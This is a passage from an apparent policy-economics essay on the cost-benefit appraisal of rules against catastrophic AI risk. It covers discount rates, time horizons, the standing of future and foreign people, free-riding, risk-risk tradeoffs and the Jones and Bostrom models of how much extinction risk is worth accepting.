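The last term covers rising consumption. The Treasury assumes consumption per person grows by 2% a year (g), and that an extra pound is worth less to people as they get richer. It sets μ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls, at 1, so the term comes to 2%. The Treasury leaves this term out for health and life, which reduces their discount rate to 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not bring people less wellbeing as their incomes rise.

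Discount rates also fall over long periods, because nobody knows what the right rate will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of £100 a century away is worth £37 today at 1% and less than £1 at 5%, an average of about £19. That is the value given by a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% average of the two rates. The February guidance therefore uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125.

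### Why a fixed catastrophe rate fails for AI policy

L covers unpredictable risks that analysts normally leave out of an appraisal, such as a natural disaster unconnected with the proposal. It also includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income.

The discount rate's allowance for disaster makes sense for a new bridge. If there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster will destroy the bridge or the town it serves, a benefit due in 20 years has an 82% chance of arriving. The people who build the bridge can't change that chance, so they can safely treat it as fixed.

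An AI safety rule is meant to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe, so if the discount rate includes that chance, the rule should change the rate. Suppose a country receives benefits worth £3 trillion every year, and an analyst discounts them at 3.5%, made up of 2.5% for impatience and rising consumption and 1% for the chance of catastrophe. The country's future is then worth £3 trillion divided by 3.5%, or about £86 trillion. If a rule permanently cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, the discount rate would fall to 3.4% and the total would rise by about £2.5 trillion. An analyst who used 3.5% both with and without the rule would calculate a gain of zero.

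Analysts can avoid this by estimating the change in probability separately, as the example rule does, but they may then count the same danger twice if they discount with L. An expert's estimate of the chance of extinction in year 20 may already allow for the possibility that something else destroys the country first. Discounting with L adjusts for that possibility again, and raises the break-even cut from 0.0048 to 0.0059 percentage points.

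The formula also wrongly makes a rule to reduce danger look less worthwhile when the danger is greater. If officials decided that AI had made the world more dangerous and raised L to 2%, the break-even cut would rise to 0.0071 percentage points.

The discount rate should include some allowance for catastrophe, because preventing an AI disaster achieves less if an asteroid strikes soon afterward. This allowance should cover only hazards that the rule doesn't affect. Analysts should estimate the AI hazard separately, with and without the rule.

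A discount rate's allowance for extinction risk alone would probably be well below 1% a year. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the UK government, used 0.1% a year, which implies a chance of about 90%.

### The 2026 review and the Treasury's reply

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommended keeping L at 1% but changing what it means. Freeman and Groom pointed out that L had combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They wanted L to represent only systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to arrive when the economy is doing well. A new airport, for example, is busiest in a boom, when people need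 the extra money least.

They moved disasters into a separate term. The possibility of a severe economic collapse gives people a reason to save, which lowers the appropriate discount rate. The two versions of the UK rate compare as follows:

| Component | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rising consumption | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
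| Rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with bond yields, surveys and foreign guidance | None | 0.125% |
| L | 1% for catastrophic risk | 1% for systematic risk |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

Freeman and Groom also proposed an exception for "social insurance" projects, which bring their largest benefits when society is in serious trouble. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. With the Treasury's consent, an analyst would set L at −0.5% for such a project, giving a total rate of 1.5%. A working group of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries welcomed the idea and suggested it could also cover flood defenses and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

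A rule to prevent AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on power grids would fit this exception well. The survivors of such a disaster would be poorer, so each pound of damage prevented would be worth more to them than a pound is to people today.

The insurance argument for a low discount rate is weaker for extinction, because there would be no impoverished survivors to help. If the rule works, people live on with the incomes they would otherwise have had, which advanced AI might have made very high. An analyst could not justify a low rate by calling the rule insurance, but could still justify one for the lives saved, using the reasoning behind the 1.5% health rate.

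For the largest and most complex projects, and for effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend setting aside standard discount rates and directly estimating people's welfare in each possible future. This suits an AI rule better than any choice of L, because the analyst can give each future its own chance of survival. For irreversible losses, they also consider real options analysis a better tool than discounting, although they make that point when discussing the environment.

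The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It formally responded to the review on October 28 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026), and the Chancellor confirmed the 3% rate in his Budget statement. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

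The new headline rate does not by itself change how analysts should treat an AI catastrophe. A 3% rate is compatible with either meaning of L, and analysts who use the same rate for the scenarios with and without a safety rule will still miss the rule's effect on survival.

### The ten-year horizon

UK departments normally appraise a regulation over ten years. This is a reasonable default for a typical business rule, because technology and markets change too much to forecast compliance costs much further ahead. Departments can use a longer period when a regulation's effects last longer, and the Treasury publishes standard discount factors for up to 60 years.

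For a rule meant to prevent a distant catastrophe, the time horizon can matter more than the discount rate. A ten-year appraisal excludes an extinction expected in year 20, so preventing it would add nothing to the rule's estimated benefits.

Discounting lowers the present value of benefits that arrive over many years. Suppose the example rule cuts the chance of extinction by a total of 1 in 10,000, in equal steps over 30 years, and firms pay the whole $100 billion at the start. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits over the full 30 years are worth $222 billion, and the rule passes easily. If the analysis counts only the first ten years, the benefits are worth $97 billion, and the rule narrowly fails. A department that expects AI risk to last for decades should therefore use the longer period, even though its forecasts for the later years will be poor.

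### How much future generations change the result

A longer horizon raises the question of whether to count people who have not been born. Assume that the US population stays at 340 million and that people live for 80 years, so 4.25 million are born each year. An analyst could value each of these lives at $10 million, though nobody can observe what people who don't exist would pay for safety. For an extinction that happens at once, the results are:

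| Treatment of people not yet born | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 34,000 |
| Counted, discounted at 7% | $4,000 trillion | 1 in 40,000 |
| Counted, discounted at 3% | $4,800 trillion | 1 in 48,000 |
| Counted, discounted at 2% | $5,500 trillion | 1 in 55,000 |
| Counted for 1,000 years without discounting | $45,900 trillion | 1 in 459,000 |
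| Counted for a million years without discounting | $42.5 million trillion | 1 in 425 million |

At official discount rates, including every future generation changes the threshold by less than a factor of two. Without discounting, the result depends almost entirely on how long the analyst thinks humanity would otherwise last.

Official guidance allows only limited use of lower discount rates. The 2003 US circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. For proposals lasting more than 50 years, the UK's February guidance requires a second calculation that leaves out impatience, the preference for having benefits sooner. This reflects the Stern Review's ethical objection to discounting for impatience. Freeman and Groom recommended dropping the second calculation and showing ministers the undiscounted costs and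 benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

### The longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that people matter equally whenever they live, that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, and that some actions today can predictably improve it.

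In 1928 Frank Ramsey, the economist whose work underlies the UK formula, called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. Even at the UK's rate of 0.5% a year for impatience, one death today counts as much as about 147 deaths in 1,000 years. Longtermists object to discounting for impatience, but their objection still allows money to be discounted on the grounds that future people will be richer.

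Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that at least 10 million billion more people could live on Earth if it can support a billion at a time for another billion years.

These totals assume that humanity would survive long enough to reach them. David Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future. With a 20% risk per century, the expectation rises from four more centuries to five, and with a 1% risk it rises from 99 to 100. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous now but that humanity will eventually make it safe can accept that condition, although an agency that relied on it would have to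 defend a forecast covering thousands of years.

### Objections from democracy and population ethics

Stephen Marglin argued in *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963) that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens, who elect it and pay for its rules. A government using the last row of the table could justify spending a year of US output, about $30 trillion, to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.4 million, and few voters would agree to that. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a similar reason for basing the public case for prevention on the interests of people alive today.

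Arthur Pigou took the opposite position in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), where he described government as a trustee for unborn generations as well as its present citizens. Governments already act as trustees for future generations when they require safe storage of nuclear waste for thousands of years. Under Marglin's view, an analyst could still give future generations some weight by counting the limited sum that present citizens would pay for humanity's survival.

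Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, raises a deeper objection. Nuclear waste would harm future people who will exist anyway, but extinction would prevent later generations from existing at all, so it is unclear that they would lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On his view, a government can consistently protect future people from nuclear waste while giving no value to the lives that extinction would prevent.

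The view that adding a person to the population is neutral is hard to maintain. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life, and nobody else is affected. If having the child is exactly as good as not having it in both cases, the two outcomes with a child must be equally good, which contradicts the assumption that one is better. John Broome develops this problem at length in *Weighing Lives* (2004).

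The main alternative, adding up everyone's wellbeing, implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have not settled on a theory that avoids both problems, so an agency can't look up the correct value of a future life as it can look up a VSL.

The dispute over how to value future lives affects whether the example rule passes a cost-benefit test only for a certain range of risk reductions. If the rule cuts the risk of immediate extinction by 1 in 10,000, it passes even if future people count for nothing. If it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, it fails when future people count for nothing and at every official discount rate in the table, but passes if the analyst counts 1,000 years of future lives without discounting.

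If extinction is 20 years away, counting only people alive today also excludes some of the people extinction would kill. Under the same population assumptions, a quarter of the residents alive then would be under 20. Excluding them raises the break-even cut at a 3% discount rate from 0.0053 to 0.0071 percentage points, a smaller increase than the one from raising the discount rate to 7%.

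## Whose losses count: domestic and global standing

The example rule's benefits cover 340 million US residents. Human extinction would also kill about 7.9 billion people in other countries. Giving them standing would lower the break-even risk reduction by a factor of up to 24. For an extinction 20 years away, switching between official discount rates would change it by less.

### The official rules on geographic scope

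The 2003 US circular gives primary emphasis to effects on citizens and residents, but agencies may also report effects on people elsewhere, according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (2026) by Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA when the circular came out. An agency could therefore publish a global figure for the example rule alongside its main, domestic one.

The withdrawn 2023 circular also treated a domestic focus as normal. However, OMB listed four situations in which an agency's main analysis might include noncitizens living abroad:

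- Harm to them is a useful proxy for harm to Americans that is difficult to estimate directly.
- Harm to them is a useful proxy for damage to national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Regulating on the basis of worldwide harm could encourage other countries to adopt or keep similar rules.
- Domestic or international law requires or supports a global calculation.

An AI safety rule might have qualified on the third ground. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the agency would normally still have had to publish a separate US estimate, unless it couldn't separate domestic from foreign effects with reasonable accuracy. Separating them is easy for extinction, because US residents would be about 4% of the dead, but harder for a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack on foreign banks that spreads to American ones.

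Agencies had long counted some effects on foreigners and ignored others without explanation, so OMB also wanted them to use the same scope for benefits and costs. If foreign customers and shareholders would bear $30 billion of the example rule's cost, a strictly domestic analysis should count only the other $70 billion. The rule would then break even at 1 in 49,000 instead of 1 in 34,000.

In the UK government's 2026 Green Book, the social value of a proposal means its value to UK residents. Development aid is an exception, since its purpose is to help people abroad. A safety rule for AI developers would not normally qualify for this exception, even if most of the people it protected lived in poor countries.

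### The precedent of the social cost of carbon

US agencies have already argued over standing in climate policy for more than a decade. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020) notes that greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere and cause damage worldwide wherever they come from. The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the number of tons a rule would prevent.

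EPA started using such estimates after a 2008 court ruling on fuel-efficiency standards, in which the judges rejected the government's decision to give emission cuts no dollar value. The Obama administration then set up a working group to produce a common figure. It said it was following the 2003 circular, but it rejected a purely domestic scope because emissions have global effects, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives these later changes:

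| Source of the estimate | Damage counted | Value per ton | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama working group | Global | $50 | Emissions in 2030, 2.5% discount rate, 2007 dollars |
| First Trump administration, 2019 power-plant rule | Domestic | $1 to $8 | Discount rates of 7% and 3%, 2016 dollars |
| Biden working group, 2021 | Global | $89 | Emissions in 2030, 2.5% discount rate, 2020 dollars |
| EPA, 2023 | Global | $140 to $380 | Emissions in 2030, discount rates of 2.5% to 1.5%, 2020 dollars |

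These rows differ in more than scope, because officials also changed the discount rates and updated the models. GAO made a like-for-like comparison using a 3% discount rate and 2018 dollars. The official estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 were $50 for worldwide damage and $7 for domestic damage, so leaving out other countries removed 86% of the benefit.

The courts have not settled whether agencies should use domestic or global figures. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the Department of Energy to use global figures in its efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a district judge in California rejected a methane rule's repeal, which relied on domestic figures. In 2022 a district judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden working group's estimates, partly because of their global scope, but an appeals court suspended his order within weeks and later dismissed the case.

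In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. He told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions, and that they should consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked a Biden-era value of $190 per ton.

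EPA went further on February 12, 2026, when it revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had supported its climate rules. In *What happens now with end of a 2009 EPA climate finding*, Yohe (2026) expected opponents to challenge the decision in court. According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, a later repeal of emissions rules lays the legal basis for EPA to stop regulating climate altogether, if the courts allow it.

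An AI rule justified only by counting foreign lives would be similarly vulnerable to a change of administration. Graham and Noe expect future guidance to require separate national and global estimates for climate rules, leaving policymakers to decide how much weight to give each. Separate estimates would work well for AI rules too, because a new administration could change the weights without discarding the analysis.

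In his guidance, Clark argues that dollar estimates of climate damage are too uncertain to use, partly because nobody can reliably predict economic growth, population or technology. Applied to AI, this argument would leave a rule with no dollar benefit to divide between Americans and everyone else, as would EPA's reasoning about soot and ozone.

### The example rule with the whole world counted

If an agency valued all 8.2 billion people at $10 million each, the loss from extinction would be $82,000 trillion. The example rule would break even if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 820,000.

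An agency could instead scale the value of a life to income:

value per life abroad = US value × (income per person abroad ÷ US income per person)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly willingness to pay for safety rises with income. If e is 1, halving income halves the value per life. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year and US output is about $30 trillion, so average output per person outside the US is around $11,000, an eighth of the US figure. With e at 1, the average value per life abroad is therefore $1.2 million.

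The last column below assumes that the rule cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, the middle value in the earlier sensitivity analysis:

| People counted | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in probability | Net benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents at $10 million | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 34,000 | −$66 billion |
| Everyone, scaled to income | $13,000 trillion | 1 in 130,000 | $30 billion |
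| Everyone at $10 million | $82,000 trillion | 1 in 820,000 | $720 billion |

Here, whether the rule passes depends on who has standing. Standing would not matter if the rule cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, because the rule would pass in every row, or by 1 in a million, because it would fail in every row.

Income scaling also adds uncertainty, because estimates of e commonly range from about 0.5 to 1.5. If everyone abroad had the average foreign income, the break-even cut would be about 1 in 310,000 at e = 0.5 and 1 in 68,000 at e = 1.5.

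### Is it fair to scale the value of life to income?

With e at 1, one American death counts as much as about eight deaths abroad. Many people find this offensive. In the 1990s, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigned much lower values to lives in poor countries, and delegates from some of those countries protested.

The best argument for scaling is that it respects the choices people make with their own money. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000. For someone who earns $11,000 a year, that is about a month's income, which they might reasonably prefer to spend on food or school fees. A government that used the US value in a poor country would make people buy more safety than they want.

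This argument holds only if the people protected also pay for the protection. If American firms and their customers bear the cost of the example rule, nobody abroad gives up food or schooling for it. Placing a lower value on the lives of people abroad then reflects only how little they could pay. US agencies already accept this objection at home, where they use the same VSL for rich and poor residents.

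Scaling also doesn't account for an extra dollar mattering more to a poor person. The 2023 circular let agencies correct for this by giving more weight to gains and losses to people on low incomes, and suggested an elasticity of 1.4. At that elasticity, a dollar for someone with an eighth of the average US income counts about 19 times as much as a dollar for an average American. A foreign life valued at $1.2 million would then count as $23 million, more than twice the US value. If e were also 1.4, the two adjustments would cancel out and every life would count equally.

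An agency could treat everyone equally without using the US value by valuing each person at $1.6 million, which gives the same worldwide total as scaling with e at 1. But it would then value American lives at about a sixth of the figure it uses for air pollution or road safety, and few US officials would accept that.

Income-scaled values are better suited to a different purpose: predicting how much other governments might contribute to a shared safety program.

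### Why countries acting alone spend too little

Reducing the risk of extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and one country's safety takes nothing away from another's. Suppose four countries face the same AI disaster, which would cost each of them $10 trillion. They can buy safety measures in blocks of $10 billion, and each block achieves less than the one before:

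| Block of spending | Cut in the chance of disaster | Benefit to one country | Benefit to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | 0.20 percentage points | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Second $10 billion | 0.08 percentage points | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| Third $10 billion | 0.05 percentage points | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Fourth $10 billion | 0.03 percentage points | $3 billion | $12 billion |
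| Fifth $10 billion | 0.02 percentage points | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Together, the countries should buy four blocks, for a net benefit of $104 billion. A country that counts only its own losses would buy just the first block. Once one country has bought it, the others have no reason to buy the second, so the net benefit is only $70 billion.

If the four countries agree to buy one block each, every country gains $26 billion. Without the agreement, the country that buys the first block gains $10 billion and the other three gain $20 billion each. All four are better off with the agreement, but each is tempted to break it, because a country that lets the other three buy three blocks gains $33 billion. This is the free-rider problem, and careful cost-benefit analysis by each government does not remove it.

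Country size changes the result. The next table shows what happens if one country pays for the whole $100 billion example rule, which cuts extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. The UK value is the transport figure of about £2 million, converted to dollars, and the small country is hypothetical:

| Country | Residents | Value per life | Benefit to its residents | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
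| United States | 340 million | $10 million | $340 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $2.7 million | $19 billion | About 1 in 1,900 |
| Small country | 5 million | $5 million | $2.5 billion | 1 in 250 |

The US has so many residents, and values each life so highly, that it can justify paying for the rule alone. The small country can't justify paying even a proportional share. If it paid $1 billion for a hundredth of the risk reduction, its residents would gain $25 million in benefits. To justify the spending, it would need a measure at least 40 times as effective per dollar as the example rule.

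Cost sharing can justify a rule that even the US would reject if it had to pay the full cost alone. Suppose the rule cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. The benefit is $34 billion to Americans and, with income-scaled values, $96 billion to everyone else. If the US paid $30 billion and other countries paid $70 billion, both sides would gain. They would still have to agree on the shares, and many governments would be tempted to understate what the rule was worth to them.

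### AI developers, and the countries without them

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. The other four-fifths would share the danger, but their governments have little direct control over those companies.

This is a problem for decisions to build AI as well as decisions to restrict it. Suppose an AI project is worth $100 billion to the US, its host country, and adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. If the US counted only its own residents, the expected loss would be $34 billion, and it would let the project go ahead. With income-scaled values, the worldwide expected loss is $130 billion, which is more than the project is worth.

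Some smaller countries have cheap ways to reduce the risk. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands can influence AI development far more than you would expect of a country of 18 million people. Governments without such a company could offer money, or make access to their markets conditional on safety standards.

How rivals respond could matter more than how an agency counts foreign deaths. If the example rule cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 on its own, its domestic benefits fall $66 billion short of its costs. If other countries also adopted rules that cut the risk by a further 1 in 10,000, that reduction would be worth $340 billion to Americans. The US rule would break even, without giving any foreigner standing, if it raised the chance of this happening by about 20 percentage points.

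Commenters on the 2023 circular disagreed about whether agencies should count foreign governments' responses to US regulation. A group of business organizations argued that one country's regulation rarely leads others to follow, because countries have a well-known incentive to free ride. Others wanted agencies to count only binding agreements, not goals or pledges. OMB replied that agencies should apply the same standards of evidence to the likely actions of foreign governments as to those of US states, and should consider free riding as well as reciprocity.

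For AI, that evidence could include draft laws abroad, the terms of negotiations and whether each government can check that the others are complying. An agency would also have to consider whether developers abroad would instead take over the work that the rule restricts.

### The case for each kind of standing

The main argument for domestic standing is that Congress gives agencies their powers, and American voters and firms pay for most of what those agencies do. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur, who argue that counting foreign benefits is a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. It therefore asks whether counting them fits the mandate Congress gave EPA, and notes that the Clean Air Act focuses on pollution's effects in the United States. Congress could avoid this dispute over AI by stating in any new law whose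 losses an agency should count.

Even without global standing, a complete analysis should include effects that return to the US from abroad, because they fall on Americans. Supporters of global standing often point to these effects. Kingdon and Rennert, for example, object that the domestic social cost of carbon used under the first Trump administration ignored spillovers from climate damage abroad and the role of reciprocity. A complete domestic analysis should also include any money Americans would willingly pay to protect people abroad.

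Spillovers also add little in the case of extinction. A drought abroad can harm Americans through trade, migration or war, and a domestic estimate may miss some of that damage. But a domestic estimate of the loss from extinction already includes the death of every American. Spillovers matter more for disasters that begin abroad and leave most people alive, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

I think the strongest argument for global standing is ethical. Many people believe a government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but letting companies endanger foreigners to benefit its citizens is much harder to defend, especially when those foreigners have no vote on the matter.

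In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that, under international law, no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury in another, provided the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. An AI catastrophe would easily be serious enough, but governments trying to prevent one would have to act before such evidence existed.

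## The costs of caution: forgone benefits and risks created by regulation

The calculations so far have varied the example rule's benefits and kept its cost at $100 billion. A rule on advanced AI can impose three kinds of cost. Developers spend money on tests, security and paperwork to comply with it. People get the benefits of the restricted systems later or not at all, and economists call these losses forgone benefits. The rule may also create a new danger, for example by shifting work to less careful developers.

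Agencies have long estimated compliance costs, because firms can report what equipment and staff they need. Forgone benefits are harder to estimate because they never appear in anyone's accounts. Gans (2024), an economist who studies how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, but nobody can say how many of the missing inventions would have helped patients.

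### Risk-risk tradeoffs

A risk-risk tradeoff is a case in which reducing one risk raises another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the standard framework in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They call the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger that it increases a countervailing risk. They then sort the tradeoffs by the kind of harm created and by who suffers it:

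| Tradeoff | Harm created | Who suffers it | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A careless rival builds the model that a careful developer held back |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | Patients wait longer for drugs that AI would have helped to find |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Other people | Hackers shut out of protected US networks attack hospitals abroad |
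| Risk transformation | Different kind | Other people | AI work moves into a weapons program that threatens another country |

Graham and Wiener advise officials to look for measures that reduce both the risk being regulated and the risk created by regulation. Protecting a model against theft might be one, since it delays few useful applications and keeps the model away from less careful users.

Graham was running OIRA when OMB issued the 2003 circular, which uses the same vocabulary. In it, OMB tells agencies to look for countervailing risks as well as side benefits, to hold both to the same standard of evidence as direct effects, and to focus on those large enough to change how the options rank. Courts have also required agencies to consider countervailing risks. In 1992 a federal appeals court sent a fuel-economy decision back to the government because officials had not dealt properly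 with evidence that smaller cars would lead to more deaths.

That year OIRA took the idea further and held up a workplace air-quality rule because of its effect on incomes. Poorer people die younger on average, so OIRA reasoned that every $7.5 million of regulatory cost would cause one death. The rule would have saved 8 to 13 lives a year, but by this reasoning its $163 million cost would have caused about 22 deaths.

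At the same rate, the example rule's $100 billion cost would cause about 13,000 deaths, a loss of $133 billion at $10 million per death. Adding the $133 billion to the $100 billion would double-count much of the loss, because the $100 billion already includes whatever people would have spent on their own safety.

### What a year's delay does to the example rule

Suppose that the example rule's $100 billion covers only compliance, and that the rule also delays AI benefits worth 1% of a $30 trillion economy for one year. The delay costs $300 billion, which raises the total cost to $400 billion and the break-even cut in extinction risk to about 1 in 8,500. Even the largest risk reduction of the three in the earlier sensitivity analysis, 1 in 10,000, is now too small, because its benefit of $340 billion is $60 billion less than the cost.

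Much depends on how long the delay lasts. The next table assumes that AI would otherwise add $300 billion a year from now on, and discounts at 3%:

| Effect of the rule on AI's benefits | Total cost of the rule | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| One year's delay | $400 billion | 1 in 8,500 |
| Five years' delay | $1.5 trillion | About 1 in 2,200 |
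| Benefits lost forever | $10.4 trillion | About 1 in 330 |

Defenders of a temporary restriction can point out that a year's delay removes less than 3% of AI's benefits, which are worth $10.3 trillion in total (compare the second and last rows). Opponents who count the full amount as a cost of the rule are treating a temporary restriction as a permanent ban.

Some delayed benefits are lost for good, however. A patient who dies during the delay gains nothing from a cure that arrives a year later. Delay also causes a permanent loss if AI raises the economy's growth rate instead of adding a fixed sum each year. If growth would jump from 2% to 10%, an economy that makes the jump a year late is about 7% smaller at every later date. The dollar value of that gap would grow by 10% a year, faster than any official discount rate, so the total present value of the loss would have no limit. To compare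 such a loss with a risk of extinction, an analyst has to ask how much more money is worth to people who are already very rich.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses a model in which AI brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction. The figures here come from the working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Unlike in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, society in this model cannot make AI safer and can only decide how long to use it.

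Jones assumes that each year of using the AI raises consumption per person by 10% (g) and carries a probability of human extinction (δ), which he sets first at 1% and then at 2%. He describes these risks as made up for illustration. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger occur at once and that survivors' consumption then stays constant.

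The benefit of extra consumption depends on the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ measures curvature, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Death has a utility of zero, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. Jones sets ū from the VSL. A VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left implies that each year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average US consumption of $40,000.

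Society should keep using the AI until one more year would cost as much as it brings:

δ × v(c) = g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At today's value of 6, a 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should never start.

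With the risk at 1%, the answer depends on γ:

| Curvature (γ) | Utility with infinite consumption (today = 6) | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The second column explains the rest. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, a gain that justifies few gambles with everyone's life.

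An agency that measures benefits in dollars will overstate very large gains. With γ at 2, a 55-fold rise in consumption increases utility by about 16%. For a benefit worth 1% of output, the overstatement is too small to matter.

People's incomes also affect how much risk they should accept. If γ is 2, an average American should accept the 10% growth at a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%.

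### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest extinction risk worth taking is:

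| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than higher consumption does, because extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. At the model's 1% discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

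A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, because the future that could be lost counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This version of the model holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate also means faster population growth. Jones shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even without this feature. If a fixed number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted, doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

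These cutoffs assume that AI would bring such medicine and that society could not get it more safely. Jones notes that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered, and that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, correcting an error in the extension's original code showed that pausing is optimal for some parameter values.

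### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases the case for building AI that far surpasses human abilities mainly on longer lives. He counts only the interests of people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom surgery is dangerous but doing nothing is eventually fatal.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

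(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

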